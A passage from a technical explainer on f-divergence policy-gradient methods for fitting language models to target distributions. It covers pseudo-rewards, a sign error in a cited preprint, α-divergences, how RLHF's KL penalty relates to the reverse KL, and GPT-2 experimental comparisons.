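| 4 | 0.05 | 0.177 | 3.531 | 3.531 | 0.262 | +0.5 | 0.818 |

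Training pushes down only the texts whose reverse-KL pseudo-reward is below the average of −1.188. Texts 2 and 3 are above it, so training doesn't push them down, even though three of the four values are negative.

To see what each divergence pushes hardest, let the policy have one adjustable number (a logit) per text, with a softmax turning the four logits into probabilities. The average push on a text's logit is then its probability times the difference between its pseudo-reward and the average pseudo-reward. Under all four divergences, text 1 goes down and the other three go up. The upward push divides as follows:

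| Text | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 44% | 49% | 60% |
| 3 | 17% | 22% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% | 26% | 10% |

The forward KL's push on each logit is exactly p(x) − π(x), so almost half of its upward push goes to text 4, which has the largest shortfall. Total variation gives the same score to a text that is slightly too rare and one that is far too rare, so it divides the upward push according to how often the policy already produces each text. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon fall in between.

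These shares hold on average. Text 4 makes up 5% of the samples, so a batch of ten misses it about 60% of the time. The forward KL then loses the source of nearly half its upward push, while total variation loses the source of only a tenth.

### The sign of the update

The same example is a useful test of an implementation, because the paper contains a sign error that is easy to copy. The theorem and its proof are correct. But in the June 2023 preprint, which carries the footer of the conference proceedings, Go and colleagues define the pseudo-reward as −f′(π/p) and then write the gradient of the divergence as the average of the pseudo-reward times ∇log π, without the minus sign needed in front of the average. Their Algorithm 1 adds f′(π/p)∇log π to the parameters, which moves them in the direction that increases the divergence.

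The correct update, with learning rate η and baseline B, is

θ ← θ + η · (−f′(π(x)/p(x)) − B) · ∇log π(x).

Checking the mistaken formula against Algorithm 1 won't reveal either error, because gradient descent on the formula produces the same wrong update. Kruszewski and colleagues print the gradient with the minus sign, and the derivation in *EMA Policy Gradient* gives the same sign. The divergences that Go and colleagues report mostly fall during training, so their experiments presumably used the right sign.

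In the four-text example, the forward KL starts at 0.199. One exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers it to 0.120, and the same step with the sign reversed raises it to 0.308.

### Close to the target

The four divergences push differently in the example because the policy is far from the target. When the policy is close to the target, most of these differences disappear. Write π(x)/p(x) = 1 + δ(x), with δ small for every text. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

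−f′(1 + δ) ≈ −f′(1) − f″(1)·δ.

The first term is the same for all texts and averages out. The remaining term is proportional to −δ, with the constant f″(1), which is 1 for the forward KL, 1 for the reverse KL and 1/2 for Jensen–Shannon as defined above. All three therefore have the same gradient direction near the target. For a text that the policy overproduces by 10%, the pseudo-rewards relative to their values at p = π are −0.091 for the forward KL, −0.095 for the reverse KL and −0.047 for Jensen–Shannon, or −0.093 when doubled to offset its smaller constant.

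Total variation has no such expansion, because its function f has a corner at t = 1. Suppose four texts each have a target probability of 0.25, and the policy gives them 0.26, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.24. The forward KL pushes the four logits by −0.010, −0.001, 0.001 and 0.010, in proportion to the errors. Total variation pushes them by −0.127, −0.123, 0.127 and 0.123. The second text gets nearly the same push as the first, though its error is a tenth the size, and the pushes would be about as large if all the errors were a hundred times smaller.

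The choice of divergence also affects the noise in the updates. As the policy approaches the target, the smooth pseudo-rewards converge to the same value for every sample, so with a baseline the updates shrink to zero. With total variation, the pseudo-rewards still jump randomly between +0.5 and −0.5 near the target. Go and colleagues give this as the reason total variation did poorly on a task where the reference model was already close to the target.

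This expansion may not cover much of real training, because δ refers to whole texts. If the policy overestimates the probability of each of 100 tokens by 1%, the ratio for the whole text is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The probability of a long text can therefore be far from the target even when the next-token probabilities are nearly right.

The expansion also fails for forbidden texts, because their ratio is infinite whenever the policy gives them any probability. Near a filter target, the divergence grows in proportion to the probability on failing texts, at a rate of f′(∞) − f′(1). Dividing by f″(1) to put the rates on a common scale gives 1 for the forward KL and 1.39 for Jensen–Shannon. So even when a policy has almost reached the target, the trade-off between removing its last failures and correcting the proportions among passing texts depends on the divergence.

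### A family between the two KLs

The α-divergences turn that trade-off into an adjustable setting. Kruszewski and colleagues use the generator

f_α(t) = (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1)), for α between 0 and 1,

which gives the pseudo-reward

((p/π)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α).

At α = 0 this is p/π − 1, the forward-KL pseudo-reward minus a constant. As α approaches 1 it approaches log(p/π), the reverse-KL pseudo-reward, again up to a constant. At α = 0.5 the divergence is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, and the pseudo-reward is 2(√(p/π) − 1). If a text is 1,000 times as likely under the target as under the policy, its pseudo-reward falls from 999 at α = 0 to 61 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.9. In practice they also cap it. In the four-text example, the share of the upward push that goes to text 4 falls from 48% to 35% to 28% at the same three values of α, compared with 26% for the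 reverse KL.

All members of the family have f″(1) = 1, so they are nearly equal when the model is close to a target that forbids nothing. They differ in the penalty on forbidden texts, which is set by f′(∞) = 1/(1 − α). This value is 1 at α = 0, 2 at α = 0.5, 10 at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.99. The penalty is finite for every α below 1, so these divergences work with a filter target, unlike the reverse KL itself.

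Kruszewski and colleagues prove a formula that separates the two kinds of error. Let A be the set of passing texts, π(A) the policy's pass rate, and π_A the policy restricted to its passing texts and rescaled to sum to 1. Then

D_α(π || p) = (1 − π(A)^α) / (α(1 − α)) + π(A)^α · D_α(π_A || p).

The first term, which the paper calls the leakage penalty, depends only on the pass rate. The second, the shape divergence, measures whether the passing texts have the right proportions. The paper illustrates the α-divergence with the three-text target (0.5, 0, 0.5) from the filter example. One policy is the reference model, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), which has the right proportions but fails the filter about a third of the time. Another is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which fails 10% of the time but strongly prefers the first text.

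| α | Reference model: total (all leakage) | Peaked policy: leakage | Peaked policy: shape | Peaked policy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 1.01 | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 34.07 | 10.01 | 0.31 | 10.32 |

Below an α of about 0.29, the reference model is closer to the target than the peaked policy is, and above it the order reverses. As α rises further, the shape term hardly changes while the leakage term grows without limit, so near α = 1 almost all of the divergence comes from failing texts.

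The pseudo-reward leads to the same conclusion. At α = 0.99, (p/π)^(0.01) is 1.07 for a passing text that the policy produces a thousand times too rarely, 0.93 for one it produces a thousand times too often, and 0 for any failing text. Because the pseudo-reward barely depends on which passing text the policy produces, training is close to plain reward maximization with a yes/no reward, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out, and protects diversity very weakly.

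The separation also suggests a way to measure the reverse KL on a filter target, where the ordinary value is infinite. Xun and colleagues report a sampler's pass rate separately and compute the KL divergences in both directions between only its passing texts and the target. The reverse KL is then finite, and any distortion in the mix of passing texts is visible even when the pass rate is high.

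## How this relates to maximizing reward with a KL penalty

Most developers who train language models by reinforcement learning never write down a target distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's choices, then maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = [average of r(x) over texts from π] − β KL(π || a).

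Developers added the KL penalty to keep the model from losing its ability to write. Together with the reward, the penalty also implies a target distribution, and maximizing the penalized reward J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to that target.

### The target inside the objective

Both terms of J are averages over the policy's texts, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E over x from π of [ r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)) ].

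Now take the reward-tilted target, p(x) = a(x)exp(r(x)/β)/Z, and write out the reverse KL:

KL(π || p) = E over x from π of [ log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z ]

= log Z − (1/β) · E over x from π of [ r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)) ]

= log Z − J(π)/β.

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Any change to the policy that raises J therefore lowers the reverse KL, even when the model can't represent p exactly. Korbak and colleagues gave this proof; earlier work had stated the optimal policy without deriving it.

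The earlier four-text example, with β = 1 and log Z = 0.738, shows the relation in numbers:

| Policy | Average reward | KL(π \|\| a) | J | KL(π \|\| p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model | 0.55 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.188 |
| The target | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.738 | 0 |
| Always the fourth text | 2.00 | 3.00 | −0.996 | 1.734 |

The last two columns sum to log Z in every row. The policy that always produces the fourth text earns the highest reward, but it has the lowest J and is furthest from the target.

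### The same gradient, divided by −β

The gradient theorem leads to the same result. For the reverse KL, f′(t) = 1 + log t, so

∇KL(π || p) = E over x from π of [ 1 + log Z + log(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x)/β ] ∇log π(x)

= −(1/β) · E over x from π of [ r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)) ] ∇log π(x).

The second line drops 1 + log Z, a constant that contributes zero to the gradient in expectation. The result is the usual KL-penalized policy gradient divided by −β. Go and colleagues describe the two formulas as equal up to the factor β and leave out the minus sign, which arises because training minimizes a divergence but maximizes a reward.

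In the four-text example, the policy starts as the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the penalized rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The reverse-KL pseudo-rewards were −1.738, −0.738, −0.738 and 0.262, which are the penalized rewards minus (1 + log Z).

RKL-DPG therefore needs no estimate of Z, unlike the other versions of f-DPG. The factor 1/β matters when copying a learning rate from one objective to the other. At β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, plain gradient descent on the reverse KL takes steps ten times as long as plain gradient ascent on J, although Adam largely cancels the difference.

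The equivalence is between objectives, but popular algorithms also change the update in their own ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) clips the update when a token's probability moves too far from its value under the previous policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Two runs with the same J can therefore end at different policies.

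### Target and divergence as separate choices

Common RLHF practice combines the reward-tilted target with the reverse KL. A developer can change either one and keep the other:

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-tilted target | RLHF with a KL penalty, RKL-DPG | KL-DPG | JS-DPG |
| Filter target | infinite | KL-DPG, rejection-sampling fine-tuning | JS-DPG |

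The target distribution depends on the reward and β but not on the divergence. In the extreme case, changing the reward or β moves the target to a lower row of the table. In their sentiment experiment, Go and colleagues kept RLHF's target and fitted models to it with four divergences, including the reverse KL that RLHF uses implicitly.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a common method in which developers generate answers with the reference model, keep the correct ones and train on them as ordinary examples. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this is KL-DPG with a fixed set of samples from the reference model.

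Korbak and colleagues object that the target implied by RLHF has a restrictive form and that β has no clear meaning. They add that a reward for single texts can't express a requirement on the distribution of texts as a whole. This is a fair complaint about how developers specify what they want, but KL-penalized training can reach more targets than the complaint implies. For any target p that gives every text some probability, the reward r(x) = β log(p(x)/a(x)) makes p the optimum. One example is the earlier target in which half the biographies are about women.

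### When β is zero

Many developers now train on verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, and some set β to 0. The objective is then the average reward alone, and the tilted target is undefined because its formula divides by β. Kruszewski and colleagues set β to 0 by default for the reinforcement-learning methods in their comparison.

Setting β to zero differs from letting it approach zero. As β shrinks, the tilted target approaches the filter target, which keeps the reference model's mix of correct answers. To see how strongly the objective protects that mix, take a policy c that produces only passing texts. With a 0/1 reward, pass rate Z and filter target p,

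J(c) = 1 − β log(1/Z) − β KL(c || p).

Only the last term depends on the mix of correct answers. A policy that always gives the same correct answer x loses β log(1/p(x)). If x has probability 0.01 under the filter target and β is 0.001, the loss is 0.0046, so raising the pass rate by half a percentage point would increase the objective more than giving all the correct answers in their target proportions. At β = 0, every distribution over passing texts is optimal.

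Starting from the reference model doesn't solve this. Suppose there are three texts with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first two pass. The policy has one logit per text and is trained on the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. The gradient for a passing text's logit is π(x) times the current failure rate, so the first text's logit at first rises twice as fast as the second's. The ratio of their probabilities starts at 2 to 1, reaches about 8 to 1 when the pass rate is 99% and about 23 to 1 at 99.9%, and keeps growing. The filter target keeps it at 2 to 1. Sampling noise and limited model capacity can't explain this loss of variety, because the gradient is exact and the policy can represent any distribution over the three texts.

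Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in such training to the reverse KL. That explanation fits runs with a positive β, but at β = 0 the objective no longer contains a finite divergence, and the drift in the example explains the loss more directly.

### α-DPG near α = 1

α-DPG arrives at plain reward maximization from another direction. Let ε = 1 − α and take a filter target. The pseudo-reward is ((p(x)/π(x))^ε − 1)/ε, and a failing text has p(x) = 0. Multiplying by ε and adding 1 leaves the direction of the average gradient unchanged and gives each text the weight

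(p(x)/π(x))^ε if x passes, and 0 if it fails.

As ε approaches zero, the weight of every passing text approaches 1. In the limit, the weight equals the verifier's reward, and the update is REINFORCE. Kruszewski and colleagues derive this limit. In training, they drop the factor 1/ε so that the update stays finite as α approaches 1.

The next term in the expansion shows what α-DPG retains just below α = 1. For a passing text p(x) = a(x)/Z, so

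(p(x)/π(x))^ε ≈ 1 − ε log(π(x)/a(x)) + ε log(1/Z).

With a 0/1 reward, the KL-penalized reward of a passing text is 1 − β log(π(x)/a(x)). So 1 − α corresponds to β, and an α of 0.999 preserves the mix of correct answers about as strongly as a β of 0.001. α-DPG differs in that it applies the penalty only to passing texts, and its log(1/Z) term gives slightly more weight to prompts that the reference model rarely solves.

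The approximation holds only when ε|log(p(x)/π(x))| is small, but the logarithm can be large for long texts. If it is 100, the weight is about 2.7 at α = 0.99, which is well away from 1, and about 1.1 at α = 0.999. Longer texts may therefore require α to be closer to 1 for the method to behave like REINFORCE.

Shrinking β moves the target toward the filter target and keeps the reverse KL as the divergence, whereas raising α keeps the filter target and moves the divergence toward the reverse KL. Both lead to the reverse KL to a filter target. This divergence is infinite, but in both cases the rescaled gradient is the gradient of the average reward.

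### Where the analogy with rewards breaks

f-DPG multiplies ∇log π(x) by a number, as REINFORCE does, so it resembles reward maximization with an unusual reward. Korbak and colleagues examined how far this comparison holds for the original DPG, which minimizes the forward KL.

Both methods estimate a gradient from a limited batch. At any one step the policy is fixed, so the numbers that multiply the gradients are fixed too, and both estimates are noisy for the same reasons. Techniques for reducing noise in reinforcement learning, such as subtracting a baseline, therefore also apply to DPG.

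They differ in what happens over many steps, because the pseudo-reward changes with the policy. Write R for a reward that depends on the policy. By the product rule,

The gradient of the expected reward is ∇E_{x∼π}[R(x)] = E_{x∼π}[∇R(x)] + E_{x∼π}[R(x)∇log π(x)].

REINFORCE uses only the second term. The first term determines whether this is the true gradient of the average:

| Method | R(x) | Average of ∇R(x) |
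|---|---|---|
| Reward only | r(x) | 0 |
| Reward with a KL penalty | r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)) | 0 |
| KL-DPG | P(x)/π(x) | the second term with its sign reversed |

For an ordinary reward, ∇R is zero. With the KL penalty, ∇R(x) is −β∇log π(x), which averages to zero, so the developer can treat the penalty as part of an ordinary reward. For KL-DPG, the two terms in the gradient of the average pseudo-reward cancel exactly, because the average of P(x)/π(x) is always Z. A developer therefore can't track KL-DPG's progress by plotting the average pseudo-reward, since any trend in the plot is estimation error.

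The same calculation applies to f-DPG in general. For the pseudo-reward −f′(t), with t = π(x)/p(x), the first term is the average of −t·f″(t)∇log π(x). It vanishes for every policy only if t·f″(t) is constant, which, among divergences with a twice-differentiable f, is true only of the reverse KL. RLHF, whose KL-penalized objective corresponds to the reverse KL, could therefore develop as ordinary reward maximization without mentioning a target distribution.

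### An early comparison on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested these objectives on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, generating texts of 25 or 40 tokens. They set 17 tasks with a yes/no test. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a topic list, and four required a classifier to assign the text to a class such as "very positive". They compared four kinds of training:

- REINFORCE with the yes/no test as the reward
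- REINFORCE with the unnormalized score P(x) = a(x)b(x) as the reward
- PPO with the yes/no reward and a KL penalty
- forward-KL fitting to the filter target, using a variant of DPG

For the "very positive" task, they drew 10,000 texts from each model and counted repeats:

| Training | Repeats among 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| Yes/no reward only | the listed examples occur once each, but repeat the same few words within the text |
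| P(x) as the reward | one text, 10,000 times |
| Reward with a KL penalty | one text 4,418 times, another 3,560 times |
| Forward KL | the listed examples occur once each, in normal prose |

Two sentences made up 80% of the KL-penalized model's output on this task. Across all tasks, Khalifa and colleagues found that 5 of the 17 KL-penalized runs lacked diversity. The KL-penalized runs earned a slightly higher average reward than forward-KL fitting. Forward-KL fitting had the best diversity overall but still produced some failing texts when training stopped.

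The second method used the same score as forward-KL fitting, P(x), but did not divide it by π(x). With P(x) alone as the reward, the best policy always produces the single passing text to which the reference model assigns the highest probability. Dividing by π(x) removes that incentive.

The comparison between the KL penalty and the forward KL is harder to interpret because the runs differed in more than the divergence. KL-penalized training fits the model to the tilted target, so the model's distance from the filter target is partly intended. Forward-KL fitting also used 2,048 texts per batch, while KL-penalized training used 256.

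The strength of the penalty probably changed during training as well. The listed settings include an initial coefficient of 0.2 and a KL target of 6, which suggest a controller that lowers β whenever the policy's KL from the reference is below 6. For the word "US", which occurs in 7 of 1,000 reference texts, the filter target's KL from the reference is only log(1/0.007) = 5.0. The controller could therefore keep lowering β even after nearly all texts passed the filter, until the penalty did almost nothing to preserve the mix of texts. The experiment shows that KL-penalized PPO can collapse in practice, but it is weak evidence about the reverse KL itself.

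Khalifa and colleagues also investigated why some texts still failed the constraint after forward-KL fitting. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", set 500 of those aside for validation and fine-tuned on the rest. This is forward-KL fitting with texts taken directly from the target. At the lowest validation loss, 56% of the fine-tuned model's texts contained the word, and higher rates came with overfitting. Noise in the policy gradient can't explain the shortfall, but the small training set might.

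### Penalty divergence and fitting divergence

Papers on reinforcement learning for language models also use f-divergences to replace the penalty toward the reference model. The objective becomes

E over x from π of r(x) − η D_f(π || a),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. This changes the optimum itself. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives

f′(π(x)/a(x)) = (r(x) − c)/η

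for some constant c. The usual penalty, KL(π || a), leads back to the reward-tilted target. The reversed penalty, KL(a || π), leads to π(x) = η·a(x)/(c − r(x)), which is a different distribution. With a 0/1 reward and η = 0.1, the two optimal policies have these pass rates:

| Reference pass rate | Penalty KL(π \|\| a) | Penalty KL(a \|\| π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 90% |
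| 8 in 1,000,000 | 15% | 90% |

The reversed penalty mostly penalizes the policy for taking probability away from failing texts, and the size of the penalty hardly depends on how rare passing texts are. The optimal policy under this penalty has a pass rate of about 1 − η whenever the reference pass rate is low.

Replacing the fitting divergence, as f-DPG does, leaves the target unchanged.

With a yes/no reward, the optimality condition also gives every correct answer the same ratio π(x)/a(x). At the optimum, both penalties therefore keep correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. If a new penalty makes a trained model's correct answers more varied, the added variety must come from how training proceeds or from the model's limited capacity.

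Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that models trained with the usual KL penalty, or with none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Their method, DPH-RL (diversity-preserving hybrid reinforcement learning), replaces the usual penalty with the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy and the reference model.

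In practice, DPH-RL applies the reward and the divergence penalty to different prompts. Before training, Li and colleagues sample several answers per prompt from the reference model and separate the prompts it almost always solves from the rest. They maximize reward on the harder prompts, using PPO's clipped objective with no penalty. On the solved prompts, they minimize only the divergence from the reference model, computed on a stored answer. With the forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the reference model's own answers.

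The target for easy prompts is therefore the reference model, while hard prompts are in the β = 0 case, where only the easy prompts' influence on the shared parameters can preserve variety. Li and colleagues report that DPH-RL beat GRPO on mathematics and database queries, both on single attempts and on the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. DPH-RL differs from GRPO in how it treats solved prompts as well as in its divergence, so this result alone doesn't show how much the divergence contributed.

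Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, replace neither the penalty nor the fitting divergence. Their method, f-GRPO, estimates an f-divergence between two groups of responses, those with above-average reward and those with below-average reward. It relies on a standard identity for f-divergences:

D_f(D⁺ || D⁻) = the largest possible value of [ average of T over D⁺ − average of f*(T) over D⁻ ],

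where D⁺ and D⁻ are the two groups, T can be any scoring function, and f* is a function derived from f. Haldar and colleagues build T from β log(π(x)/a(x)), so that improving the estimate means raising the policy's probability of good responses and lowering that of bad ones. The policy supplies the scores that separate the groups, and training pushes the estimated divergence up. In f-DPG, the policy is one of the two distributions compared, and training pushes the divergence down.

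Haldar and colleagues also derive what f-GRPO converges to with infinitely large groups and exact optimization in each round. For the divergences they list, each round leaves probability only on responses whose reward exceeds the previous policy's average, in proportion to their probability under the reference model. With a yes/no reward, those are the passing responses, so the first round would produce the filter target. With a graded reward, the average rises every round until only the responses with the highest reward remain. The choice of f doesn't change either endpoint. Haldar and colleagues report better results than GRPO on mathematical reasoning, but those gains are little evidence of which divergence best fits a policy to a fixed target.

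## Which divergence works: results on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters

A fair comparison of divergences holds the target fixed and changes only the divergence. Go and colleagues ran the first such comparison in 2023, with four divergences and thirteen tasks, and concluded that Jensen–Shannon is a reasonable default. Their evidence for this is strongest in the comparison with forward KL on rare words and weaker elsewhere.

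### Tasks and measurements

The tasks set targets for positive sentiment, a required word (four words, each with a filter target and a reward-tilted target, for eight tasks), the gender and profession of people in biographies, regard for Muslims, news summaries, and Python functions. The policy was GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, except for summaries (T5-small) and code (a GPT-Neo model of about the same size as GPT-2 small). Texts had at most 40 tokens, or 128 for summaries and code.

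KL-DPG, TV-DPG and JS-DPG can run on all thirteen tasks, but RKL-DPG can run on only seven because the reverse KL to a filter target is infinite.

For every policy, Go and colleagues tracked all four divergences from the target, whichever one the training minimized. They also tracked the alignment score, the entropy, the KL from the reference model and the spread of the pseudo-rewards. On sentiment and words they added three measures of the generated text:

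- Self-BLEU-5 measures how many short word sequences different samples share. A high value means that the samples resemble each other.
- Distinct-1 falls when a text repeats its own words.
- Perplexity is low when a separate model, DistilGPT-2, gives the text a high probability. It serves as a rough measure of fluency.

The paper reports most of its results as training curves. It gives tables of final values only for the sentiment and word tasks, so for the other tasks its results mainly support rankings of the divergences.

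The divergence values are importance-sampling estimates, which can miss the most important failure here by making a collapsed policy look much closer to the target than it is. If the samples come from the policy, parts of the target to which the policy gives almost no probability rarely appear among them. In the earlier two-outcome example, the target gives each outcome 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001, so the true forward KL is 2.76. A batch of 100 samples from the policy contains only the first outcome about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then −0.35.

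### Sentiment: high scores from a narrower range of texts

On the sentiment target, which uses the tenth power of a classifier's probability, RKL-DPG has the same objective as RLHF. It reached by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest alignment score, but it did not lower the other three divergences. The other methods lowered all four, and JS-DPG did best overall.

The final values, with the paper's spreads in brackets, were:

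| Method | Entropy | Self-BLEU-5 | Distinct-1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-DPG | 159.1 (9.6) | 0.62 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 58.9 (7.5) |
| TV-DPG | 157.6 (8.9) | 0.65 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 59.5 (5.3) |
| JS-DPG | 158.0 (8.6) | 0.64 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 59.7 (6.2) |
| RKL-DPG | 151.0 (8.0) | 0.70 (0.01) | 0.87 (0.01) | 53.2 (4.1) |

The entropy gap is about as large as the spreads, so it would be weak evidence by itself. Self-BLEU separates RKL-DPG from the others much more clearly. Distinct-1 hardly changes, so individual RKL-DPG texts aren't repetitive. Each text is fluent, but the texts are too similar to each other, as one would expect from a policy that covers only part of its target.

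The entropy values seem to be in natural-log units for a whole text, since they come to about 4 per token, close to the logarithm of the perplexity. If so, a difference of 8 means that RKL-DPG spreads its probability over about 1/3,000 as many texts as KL-DPG does (e⁸ is roughly 3,000).

The more diverse policies can produce texts that the target almost excludes. Go and colleagues print six sample texts for each method. The classifier gives all six RKL-DPG texts a score of 1.00, but three of the six JS-DPG texts score 0.06 or less. The target gives a text with a score of 0.06 less than a trillionth of the weight of a fully positive one, so it should contain practically none of them. Six texts are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that JS-DPG can remain well short of the target even with the best overall fit of the four.

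### Required words: the forward KL loses on its own measure

On the word tasks, KL-DPG did worse than every other version, even when Go and colleagues measured the fit by forward KL. The final values across the four words were:

| Method | Share of texts with the word | Self-BLEU-5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-DPG | 0.45 (0.09) | 0.66 (0.02) | 90.6 (11.7) |
| TV-DPG | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.01) | 80.5 (8.8) |
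| JS-DPG | 0.66 (0.14) | 0.67 (0.01) | 79.5 (8.8) |
| RKL-DPG | 0.60 (0.20) | 0.66 (0.02) | 79.5 (7.8) |

If JS-DPG ends with a lower forward KL than KL-DPG, then KL-DPG did not reach its optimum. By definition, no policy of the same architecture has a lower forward KL than the one that minimizes it. The result therefore shows how well each gradient trains a policy with a given number of samples, not which policy is best under forward KL.

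Go and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the high variance of the forward-KL pseudo-reward, which is plausible because the words are so rare. With the batch size of 258 they list for these tasks, fewer than one batch in four contains "amazing" at the start of training. "Wikileaks" appears in about one batch in 480, so the forward KL gets its whole signal from an occasional sample with a very large weight. The failed runs that Xun and colleagues saw on their rarest behaviors fit the same pattern.

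Whether 0.66 is a good score depends on the target. The table must include the reward-tilted target, since RKL-DPG can't run on the filter target. The paper gives β = 0.1 for sentiment but no separate value for the words. If β was also 0.1 for the words, and all the rows refer to the tilted target, then the target's average is 0.65, based on the rates calculated earlier for the four words. JS-DPG would then match that average almost exactly, and KL-DPG would fall 0.20 short. Errors on individual words could still cancel out in the average, for example too little "amazing" and too much "Wikileaks". If the table instead uses the filter target for the methods that can run on it, the right score for those methods is 1, and all of them are far from it.

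On the word tasks, RKL-DPG again tended toward lower entropy, but its Self-BLEU was the same as that of the others, and Go and colleagues found no significant difference in the diversity of the generated sentences. The loss of variety seen on the sentiment task therefore didn't clearly recur.

### Gender and religion

In the biography task, half of the texts should be about women and all should contain a word from a science list. RKL-DPG, which uses the reverse KL, fit this target best, although with lower entropy, and KL-DPG fit it worst. On another task, RKL-DPG failed on three of the four divergences.

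The printed samples suggest that all four policies were still far from meeting the science requirement. Of the 28 biographies, seven per method, 16 contain a science word. RKL-DPG has the most of these, five of seven, but only one of its seven biographies is about a woman.

On the regard task, the ratio between the average scores for Muslims and Christians rose from 0.677 to 0.801, averaged over the methods, which closes about 38% of the gap to parity. TV-DPG did poorly on this task because the reference model starts close to the target.

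### Summaries and code

Both tasks have a filter target for each prompt, which rules out RKL-DPG. JS-DPG converged closer to the target than KL-DPG on both. Training raised the share of Python functions that ran without an error and reduced violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide.

The summaries also moved closer to human-written ones, as measured by word overlap (ROUGE), although training never used the human-written summaries. That is encouraging because the test checks only the names in a summary, so a summary can pass and still be wrong. In one printed example, a TV-DPG summary passes although it has the boxer Floyd Mayweather fighting "for" Manny Pacquiao, his opponent in the article. Changing the divergence cannot correct such errors, because the target allows them.

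### Scaling from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task on larger versions of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Each method's alignment score rose steadily with model size, and the methods ranked in broadly the same order. They take the smooth trend as a sign that their findings will hold for still larger models.

The scaling runs support part of that claim. The contrast between RKL-DPG and the other methods persisted in larger models, so it doesn't appear to be peculiar to very small ones. But those runs used the sentiment task, on which KL-DPG trained normally. The paper's most striking result, KL-DPG's failure on rare words, comes from other tasks, where model size never varied. A larger model might do better on those tasks because it represents the target more closely, or it might do no better because its batches contain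 just as few passing texts.

### The frontier and the case for Jensen–Shannon

Go and colleagues found that for most targets, one or a few methods did best on all the divergences at once. Cases where each method did best on the divergence it minimizes, as one might have expected, were the exception. The best methods varied with the target, so the paper names no divergence as best for every target.

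Go and colleagues plot alignment against diversity for sentiment, the two kinds of word target and the gender task. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. RKL-DPG is at one extreme, with high alignment and low diversity, and KL-DPG is at the other. JS-DPG lies between them and is on the frontier in every plot.

Being on the frontier is a modest result when only four methods are compared. The methods with the highest alignment and the highest diversity are always on it, barring ties, so RKL-DPG and KL-DPG are also on it wherever they are the extremes. The plots also show that no other method beat JS-DPG on both measures, which could have happened to a method between the extremes.

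An untrained policy would score very well on diversity because it is still the reference model, so some of KL-DPG's diversity on the word tasks may only reflect that it had learned less. The frontier counts all entropy as diversity, including entropy from texts that the target excludes, so distance to the target is the better measure when it can be estimated reliably.

The better argument for Jensen–Shannon is its consistency. It works with filter targets, depends less than the forward KL on a few huge weights, and avoids the noise of total variation near the target. Go and colleagues do not single it out as the weakest method in any of their task results. A developer who can do only one run on an unfamiliar target has good reason to choose it, though it may not give the best result.

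### How much the comparison can settle

The batch size differed between tasks, and it lines up closely with the results for KL-DPG:

| Task | Texts per batch | Reported result for KL-DPG |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2,048 | lowers all four divergences; JS-DPG is best overall |
| Regard | 2,048 | TV-DPG is the one with the reported weakness |
| Required words | 258 | behind all the others |
| Gender and science | 258 | behind all the others |
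| Summaries | 258 | behind JS-DPG |
| Code | 258 | behind JS-DPG |

Forward KL did clearly worse only in the runs with small batches. Khalifa and colleagues had used 2,048 texts per batch for their forward-KL runs. Batch size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because KL-DPG still trailed on "amazing" when Go and colleagues raised the batch to 2,048, but that result covers only one word. Developers who already plan to use large batches may gain less from switching from forward KL to Jensen–Shannon than in the main results.

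Go and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters on KL-DPG and used them for every method. This should favor KL-DPG, so the results where another method does better are more convincing. The ranking among the other three is still uncertain, since a separate search might improve any of them. The best learning rate for KL-DPG, whose gradient has rare, very large weights, is unlikely to be the best one for total variation, whose pseudo-rewards all have the same size.

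The spreads, given in brackets, matter most for the word results, but Go and colleagues don't define them or state how many random seeds they used for the main tasks. JS-DPG leads KL-DPG by 0.21 in the share of texts with the word. If the brackets are standard errors and the two results are independent, this lead is only 1.3 times its standard error. If they are standard deviations over the four words, the lead is about 2.5 times its standard error. The lead of 0.06 over TV-DPG and RKL-DPG is small either way. Every method was tested on the same four words, so a word-by-word comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper tabulates only the combined figures and shows the separate words in plots.

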